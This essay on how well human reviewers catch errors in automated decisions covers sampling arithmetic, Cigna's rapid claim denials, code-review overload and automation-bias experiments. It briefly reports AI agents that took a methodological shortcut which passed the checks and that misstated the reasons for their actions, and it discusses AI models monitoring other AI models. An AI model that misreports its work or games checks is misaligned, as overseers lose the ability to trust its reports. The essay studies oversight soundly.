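Two competent people can read the same complete file and reach different answers. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, who each examined 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with the consensus of three experts. The diagnoses matched in 75.3% of the 6,900 readings. The match rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Before discussing the biopsies, the three experts had agreed unanimously on just 75% of them. The measured accuracy of software that detects atypia would therefore depend heavily on which pathologist supplied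 the diagnoses it was checked against.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the system makes few of its own. Suppose the system gets 1% of 60,000 claims wrong, and the benefits agency's reviewers, who decide the same claims without seeing its answers, get 3% wrong. If each claim has only two possible answers and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the reviewers and the system will disagree on about 2,364 claims. The system will be wrong on about 582 of these and the reviewers on about 1,782. If the agency assumed its reviewers were always right, it would conclude that the system got 3.9% of claims wrong instead of 1%.

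Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If an agency trained all its reviewers with a manual that misstated the savings limit, they would all make the same mistake. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases on which experts consistently agree, but only where there is reason to believe that the consistency comes from expertise.

The answer can also depend on whether the agency asks about the facts or about how the law applies to them. Reviewers may agree that a claimant's former partner slept at her home three nights a week and still disagree about whether the two were living together in the legal sense. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that developers sometimes use factual descriptions to train systems meant to judge whether someone broke a rule. If the law leaves the question open, there may be no correct answer until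 a tribunal settles it.

### Long texts, code and agents

A reviewer can check a benefit amount by recalculating it, but checking a twenty-page medical assessment or a thousand lines of code may take as long as producing it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code worked because the agent had written it. Others said that after asking an agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code.

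Some of these developers still read every line, at least for serious work. Many used quicker substitutes. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, skimmed the code for anything odd, or accepted the code if it passed its tests. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. But most of the participants were experienced programmers at well-resourced firms, and reviewers with less training would probably find the work harder.

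With tests, checking code can take much less work than writing it, but only for the behaviour the tests cover. One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. But somebody would then have to check that the tests did, which could be just as difficult.

A correct result may not show that an agent used a sound method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly's data to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's limits and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically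 wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for a different group of flies.

The researchers found the shortcut by going back over the agent's work, but that can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through it, twice as long as the benefits agency's reviewers have for a whole file. Checking the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map would probably be quicker, but it wouldn't show how the agents had reached it.

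An agent's summary of its actions is one more output that someone has to verify. Reviewers can check it against records created by the software that the agent acts on. If a benefits agent reports that it checked a claimant's earnings with the tax office, the tax office's own log will show whether any request arrived. One developer in the interviews estimated that his agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and that it sounded very confident even then. Training a system to win reviewers' approval may make its reports even less reliable.

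### Recovering the missing answers

The simplest way to check a system's approvals is to follow up the approved cases, but this takes time. The lender Monedo, for example, could not classify a loan as bad until the borrower was three months behind, and a lender may make thousands more decisions while it waits. Follow-up also can't show whether a refusal was right unless the lender can find out whether the applicant repaid a loan from another lender. A benefits agency can learn something from appeals, but appeal figures leave out people who accept a wrong refusal.

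Randomly granted cases fill this gap directly. Of the 1,967 loans Monedo granted at random, 66% went bad instead of the usual 39%, or about 531 extra bad loans. At the average loan of $375 that Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit calculations, the extra losses would come to about $199,000 before interest if the lender recovered nothing. For other organisations, the consequences would be harder to accept. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants by lottery, and a benefits agency that chose claims for fraud investigation at random would have to investigate many honest people.

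A lender can estimate the missing outcomes more cheaply. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly assign each refused applicant an outcome, using the probability of default from an earlier score. They then test the model on approved and refused applicants together, and repeat the process until the average result settles. One of their measures, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, was how well a model ranks good applicants above bad ones. Estimates based only on approved loans were typically off by 0.123, compared with 0.011 for the new method. The researchers could verify this improvement only because Monedo had made the random loans, and a lender without such loans would have to trust the earlier scores.

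Differences between officials can also help establish whether a refusal was right. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that one official may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. If cases reach officials more or less at random, the outcomes of the lenient officials' cases give some evidence about the people whom strict officials refuse. This requires no extra loans, but it reveals little about applicants whom every official would refuse.

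When reviewers make mistakes or disagree, the agency can use double-blind second decisions. Two reviewers decide the same claim without seeing each other's answer or the system's, and a third settles any disagreement. If each of the three is wrong 3% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final answer will be wrong in only about 0.26% of claims. Most of the remaining disagreements with the system would then be the system's errors. However, the agency's ten reviewers could check only about 29,000 claims this way, instead of 60,000. The 0.26% figure would also be too low if the reviewers shared a misunderstanding, such as the one about the savings limit.

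For agents, the equivalent remedy is an action log that the agent cannot write or edit. Someone has to build it into every database and service the agent uses, store it securely and protect the personal data it contains. Reading the whole log would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so inspectors need a few quick, informative checks. In another task at the biology laboratory, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so he could see at a glance whether the plotted lines did too. But some errors would pass this check. Python numbers the first video frame 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moved data between the two could attach every label to the wrong frame and still produce a plausible graph.

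## Choosing how many outputs to inspect

Once reviewers can work out the right answer in a single case, the agency has to decide how many cases to give them, which depends heavily on the purpose of the review. Measuring the system's error rate takes a few thousand files, but correcting most of the wrong decisions can mean reading most of the million files.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers draw n claims at random and find no errors. If the system gets a share p of claims wrong, each claim they draw has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants n to be large enough that a clean sample would be unlikely, with a probability of at most 5%, if the error rate were p or higher. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

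n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1%, n is 2,995. An agency that reads this many claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the system gets fewer than one claim in a thousand wrong. The 95% means that if the true error rate were one in a thousand or more, a sample of this size would contain no errors at most one time in twenty.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A sample of n cases with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the agency's reviewers read 60,000 claims and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.005%, or 50 wrong decisions in a million.

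| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Work at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 11 days for one reviewer |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Six months for one reviewer |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | A year for five reviewers |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | A year for fifty reviewers |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so 2,995 claims would give the same assurance for 100 million decisions as for one million. Assessing several groups separately requires more claims. An agency that wanted the same assurance for each of 20 districts would need 59,900 claims, nearly as many as its ten reviewers can read in a year.

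The system in the example gets 1% of claims wrong, so its samples will contain errors. Reviewers can estimate the error rate with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of claims inspected. The margin is 0.36 percentage points with 3,000 claims and 0.08 with 60,000. Inspecting twenty times as many claims makes the estimate about four and a half times as precise, but few managers would act differently as a result.

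There is no such shortcut for correcting errors. The ten reviewers can correct only about 600 of the 10,000 errors. Correcting half of them would mean reading half a million claims at random, which would take about 83 reviewers.

Rare faults also take a lot of work to find. The agency would need about 43 reviewers, reading 26% of all claims, to cut the chance of missing all ten of a year's mishandled foreign pensions from 54% to 5%. A reviewer who found one of the ten would correct it along with hundreds of unrelated mistakes and might not realise it was part of a pattern.

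All these figures hold only if reviewers notice every error in the claims they inspect. If they notice only half, an error rate of 0.1% appears to be 0.05%, and the clean sample has to grow from 2,995 claims to 5,990.

### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

An agency that already suspects a group of claims can use a stratified sample, dividing the claims into groups and drawing at random within each. Suppose 2,000 of the million claims involve a foreign pension. A simple random sample would include about 120 of them. If the reviewers instead read all 2,000, which takes about 3% of their year, and draw the other 58,000 from the remaining claims, they are certain to see the ten that the system mishandles.

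The agency then has to weight the results. Suppose 5% of the foreign pension claims are wrong. The reviewers will find 100 errors there and about 575 in the rest of their sample, so about 1.1% of all the files they read will contain errors. That overstates the overall error rate because foreign pension claims make up a larger share of the sample than of all claims. The 575 errors represent about 9,900 among the 998,000 other claims, and adding the 100 gives the true total of 10,000.

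Stratifying helps only with groups that somebody has thought of and that can be identified from the agency's records. If the claim form has no box for foreign pensions, nobody can sort claims by whether the claimant has one.

Many managers would prefer risk-targeted sampling, in which reviewers get the claims that look most doubtful. Suppose 40% of all errors (an invented figure) are in the 60,000 claims with the highest risk scores. Reviewers who read those claims could correct 4,000 errors instead of 600. For an agency that mainly wants to protect claimants, this is a very strong argument for targeting.

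But the agency then learns almost nothing about the other 940,000 claims. In this example, 6.7% of the files the reviewers read are wrong, compared with 0.64% of those they don't read, and the agency can calculate only the higher figure. If the score treats foreign pensions as routine, the reviewers will also miss the ten mishandled claims every year. Random samples would have only a 4.5% chance of missing all ten every year for five years.

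A score trained on reviewers' past findings can make this worse. Reviewers check more of the kinds of claims where they found errors before and find more errors there, so retraining the score ranks those claims even higher. Like the lender who never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the agency doesn't find out whether the claims it didn't review contained errors.

A mixed sample avoids most of this while correcting nearly as many errors. If the reviewers read 57,000 claims chosen by risk and 3,000 drawn at random from the rest, they still correct roughly 3,800 errors. They should also find about 20 errors in the random part, which would let the agency estimate that the claims outside the targeted group contain between 4,000 and 10,000 errors. This range is wide, but an agency that reviews only targeted claims can't estimate that number.

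### Letting software check first

Another option is automated pre-screening, in which a second program checks every output and passes the suspicious ones to people. Suppose the checker flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. It would flag 9,000 errors and 49,500 correct decisions, a total of 58,500 claims, which the ten reviewers have just enough time to read. In theory, they would correct 9,000 errors a year instead of 600.

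This works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose half of the system's 10,000 errors come from a data feed that drops claimants' second children, and the checker uses the same feed. The checker will pass all 5,000 of those decisions as correct and flag 90% of the other 5,000 errors. The reviewers will correct 4,500 errors and miss 5,500, when the agency expects them to miss 1,000. A test using ordinary arithmetic mistakes would still show the checker catching 90%, because it wouldn't include errors from the shared feed.

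The agency can find out by sampling the claims that the checker passed. The reviewers have time to read about 1,500 claims beyond the flagged ones, and a random sample of unflagged claims is probably the best use of that time. In a sample of that size, they would expect to find about two errors if the checker worked as advertised and about nine if it shared the system's blind spot.

AI developers already use one model to check another. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's outputs. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share some misunderstandings. Giving the second copy different instructions or evidence might help, as might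 using another company's model, though two companies may well train on much of the same text.

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that AI can't relieve human reviewers by checking AI, because a checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too. He also says that a person who approves outputs because the checker passed them is certifying something nobody has reviewed. He is right about the second point, but checking the checker takes less work than checking every output, since reviewers can estimate how much it misses from a random sample of the outputs it passed.

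Software is unusually well suited to automatic checks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that programs can verify other programs' outputs and errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner must assess legal work. A benefits claim falls between the two because software can recheck the sum but not whether two people live together as a couple.

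### 1.2 seconds per claim

An organisation can also have a person sign every decision but spend almost no time on each, which keeps costs down. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes such a case at Cigna, a health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Cigna's PxDx process compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a doctor employed to review claims (a "medical director"), who can sign a denial. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

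According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours total. At ten minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 140 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

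Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting more than 17,800 extra denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A conventional review of each denial would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on doctors doing much less work.

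Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. Its website states that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna also told reporters that the review happens after patients have been treated. Becker's Payer Issues' summary of the rebuttal, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, adds that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

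Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's numbers, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of five million claims. The percentages show that most claims never need a doctor, but not how long a doctor spends on the ones that do. Cigna's better argument is that a denial can be correct even if it took a second. If the policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, a doctor may have little to think about. But the diagnosis code on a claim may leave out the reason for the test. One patient's doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay until an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified.

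Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). But it let three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties as the plans' administrator. Under the plans, a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to take the plaintiffs' account of PxDx as true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

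Three other plaintiffs could not pursue that claim because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence to rebut it. Patients have little way of knowing how closely anyone reviewed their insurance claims.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides signed, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors consider the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. On 30 October 2026, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Both sides had proposed setting the trial date after the court rules on that request. A similar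 case is under way in Connecticut.

### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

Outputs can also end up getting less review without anyone planning it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

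The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment.

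The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share of the total, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. A year later, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may not have been catching much in the first place, or these measures may miss the damage, since they leave out outages, security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out hidden harms. Experienced engineers could help settle the question by carefully reading a random sample of the changes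 that no human had reviewed.

The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools, so He and colleagues do not treat its productivity gains as typical. They advise other companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

### Limiting the output

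Naito would go further and limit how much material reaches reviewers. He writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. For the benefits agency, V × L is 1,000,000 claims times a quarter of an hour, or 250,000 hours a year, far more than the 15,000 hours available.

His main concern is growth. Suppose an office has twice the reviewers it needs, but its workload grows by 30% a year. With no hiring, the workload exceeds what the reviewers can handle after 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Hiring another tenth of the original staff every year delays this by a little over a year. Halving the growth rate to 15%, with no hiring, extends the total to about five years. Hiring keeps up only if the number of reviewers grows at the same compound rate as the work.

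Naito applies this to institutions where anyone can submit documents and nobody can check them mechanically, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. He also cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The argument fits a benefits agency less well, because the number of claims depends mostly on how many people are out of work or ill.

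Under his proposal, institutions would estimate the burden of each submission from things they can count, such as pages and references, and cap the hours reviewers spend on submissions in each period. Anyone who sends in too many submissions, or very heavy ones, would have to wait personally before each extra one enters the queue, so that rich applicants couldn't pay to avoid the delay.

The cap protects reviewers from overload, but the unread backlog can still grow. Naito shows that when demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand that reviewers accept falls towards zero. In his simulation, which uses assumed inputs, the scheme typically delays overload by three years compared with strengthening review alone. A cap may also face legal obstacles. In 2007 the US patent office limited the number of claims an applicant could make as of right,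 but it withdrew the limit two years later after a court challenge.

Making benefit claimants wait for their money would be cruel, but an agency could cap its system's refusals instead. The software could pay claims automatically but refuse one only when a reviewer had fifteen minutes to read the file. A similar rule at Cigna, with ten minutes per denial, would have forced the company to either hire many more doctors or go back to paying small claims. The agency would pay some people who weren't entitled to benefits, and it would need to decide how much money it could afford to lose this way.

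### Auditing what staff understand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. In the large open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues analysed, the amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell. They argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. They propose sampling people's understanding of the outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

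In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose and study a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They then question the staff responsible, who may not use AI to answer. Between them, the staff must know the design thoroughly and be familiar with the main results, but they don't have to explain how the model's internals produce its behavior, which the field often can't explain either. If they fail, they must stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

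The idea has practical advantages. One contribution may consist of hundreds of changes to the code, so a single meeting can cover far more than a line-by-line review. Staff who know they may have to explain their work also have a reason to read it. At the benefits agency, an auditor could pick a signed refusal and ask the reviewer to explain it from the file. A reviewer who had signed it in a second would find that difficult.

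Bodkin and colleagues present this as a proposal, so nobody yet knows how well the audits would work in a laboratory. People can understand a design and still miss a mistake in it, and a team could study hard for the meeting without having understood the work when they approved it. Even if auditors questioned the staff behind 30 randomly chosen contributions and all of them passed, there could still be nobody at the laboratory who understands as many as 10% of its contributions. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to pick important contributions, which is sensible for safety, but auditors would then learn little about the rest.

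## Getting reviewers to notice and correct errors

Reviewers may approve a wrong decision or replace a correct decision with a wrong one. At the benefits agency, 99 in every 100 files are correct, so reviewers have far more opportunities to introduce an error than to correct one.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the system gets a share e of claims wrong. Reviewers turn a wrong output into a right one with probability h, and turn a right output into a wrong one with probability f. The wrong decisions that remain after review are the errors that reviewers left alone plus the correct decisions that they spoiled:

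final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

The agency's system has an error rate of 1%. If reviewers correct half of the errors (h = 50%) and change one correct decision in a hundred to a wrong one (f = 1%), the final error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.49%. If the agency hired 167 reviewers to check all one million claims, they would correct 5,000 errors and introduce 9,900, raising the number of wrong decisions from 10,000 to 14,900.

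Review reduces errors only when eh is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that

h / f > (1 − e) / e.

With e = 1%, the right-hand side is 99, so reviewers have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. If f stays at 1%, even reviewers who corrected every error would leave 9,900 wrong decisions, 100 fewer than without review. The table uses h = 50% and f = 1% throughout.

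| System's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review | Ratio of h to f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 108,000 | 4 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 34,500 | 19 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 19,800 | 49 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 14,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,490 | 999 |

The same reviewers do a lot of good when a system makes many errors and a lot of damage when it makes few, which is another reason to send them the doubtful claims. In the earlier example of risk-targeted sampling, 4,000 of the 60,000 riskiest claims were wrong. Reviewers with these rates would correct 2,000 of those errors and spoil 560 correct decisions. If they read 60,000 randomly chosen claims instead, they would correct 300 errors and spoil 594 correct decisions.

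The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but an agency may consider some mistakes worse than others. If checking every claim corrected only wrongful refusals and introduced only wrongful payments, it would still be worthwhile for an agency that considered a wrongful refusal more than twice as harmful as a wrongful payment.

It is hard to raise h without also raising f, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will change more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones. Some official guidance overlooks this. Green describes documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. But a perfect reviewer at the benefits agency would override only 1% of claims. If that reviewer had to override 5% to look independent, they would correct all 10,000 errors in the million claims but also overturn 40,000 correct decisions. Green's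 own objection is that if officials distrust an algorithm enough to want people to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Green divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into omission and commission errors. A benefits reviewer makes an omission error by failing to look for a missing second child because the screen shows no warning, and a commission error by approving a refusal for excess income when the payslips show a lower figure. Green also cites research finding that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

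Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An algorithm can also change which considerations people attend to. Green describes experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk score, without realising it.

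Vigilance also declines when little happens, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. In the related rarity effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is partly a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a mismatch between the claim form and the payslips appears in 90% of wrong files and 5% of correct ones. A file with a mismatch then has a 95% chance of being wrong if half of all files are wrong, but only a 15% chance if 1% are. In the second case, a reviewer who investigates every mismatch will find no error about five times out of six, and may well start letting mismatches pass.

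Experiments can therefore overstate reviewers' performance, because researchers usually include many more targets than people encounter at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, half the mammograms that radiologists read were cancer cases, a far higher proportion than in a screening clinic.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues review studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never learn to do a task if an AI system does it for them. Some of this evidence is only loosely related to reviewing. For example, one study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that officials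 will miss errors in benefits calculations.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on reliance. He reports that people who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time than people whose system helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. An agency that tested its reviewers in their first week could therefore get a much better result than it would a year later.

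A reviewer who approves everything has h = 0 and f = 0, so the error rate doesn't change. Such a review wastes money but adds no errors, because reviewers add errors only when they override correct outputs.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

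| Experience | Correct after a correct suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Overall error rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to these results with e = 30%, the share of wrong suggestions among the 40. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. The very experienced radiologists did barely better than that, and the others did worse. However, the choice of category is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the roughly 20% of "errors" after correct suggestions may be ordinary disagreement, like that among pathologists about biopsies. This would make the radiologists look worse than they were.

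The drop after wrong suggestions is too large for this to explain, but it may be larger or smaller in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were given simulated advice rather than a working product's. The system was also wrong unusually often. Radiologists who noticed this might have become more careful than they would be with a reliable system, so the experiment could understate the problem.

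AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which the same 10 readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The 60 mammograms in the final analysis included 14 with cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods when they had the tool.

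The readers handled false alarms better. On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The researchers concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. Another possible explanation is that the tool made readers less willing to recall anyone, so they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Under either explanation, unmarked images got less scrutiny than they needed. A benefits system that highlights doubtful entries could likewise reduce scrutiny of the entries it doesn't highlight.

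Experience helped much more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in the mammogram study were not. Still, both studies suggest that an agency should be reluctant to give the reviewing to its newest staff, although their time costs least.

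### Advice about defendants and applicants

Judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, and Green reads the evidence as showing that this usually makes the results worse. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores has widened racial disparities in detention.

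Researchers can't count the decisions that judges made worse, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The comparison between defendants with the same score avoids this problem, but judges could still be responding to something in the case that the score leaves out.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how each person would do. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" model also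 used gender and nationality.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither. They earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The professionals could see how much weight the model gave each characteristic. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

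The professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one. Without advice, they had favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model, which strongly favoured men, reversed it. Neither model removed the bias between nationalities. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

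However, the professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their experiment shows that people can ignore most of what a system recommends and still pass on its bias. If a system's recommendations change only one choice in twenty, but always in favour of men, women as a group will lose jobs and no individual reviewer will notice having done anything unusual.

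People's choices resembled the advice more closely in a University of Washington hiring experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, and their choices reflected the bias. The equal qualifications may have contributed, because participants with no other reason to prefer one candidate could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker.

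### Reviewers who do catch errors

Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical conversations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers introduced no errors of their own, they corrected about 88% of the original errors. With errors this common, review would be worthwhile even if reviewers were much less careful.

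The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an example closer to the benefits agency. Its staff take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors, a finding Green acknowledges despite being otherwise pessimistic about human oversight.

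The doctors and the call screeners probably had an important advantage over the radiologists, because they could compare the output with evidence that the system didn't have. A doctor checking a note of her own consultation remembers what the patient said, and a screener has just heard the caller's account, which isn't in the county's records. The radiologists had only the same image that the system was supposed to have analysed.

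Judges also know things that a risk score leaves out, so extra information can't be the whole explanation. Incentives may also matter. A judge risks public criticism if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but hears nothing more about a detained defendant who would have been harmless. This gives the judge a reason to override the score toward detention, whether or not the score is wrong. A doctor correcting a note has little to gain from changing an accurate sentence.

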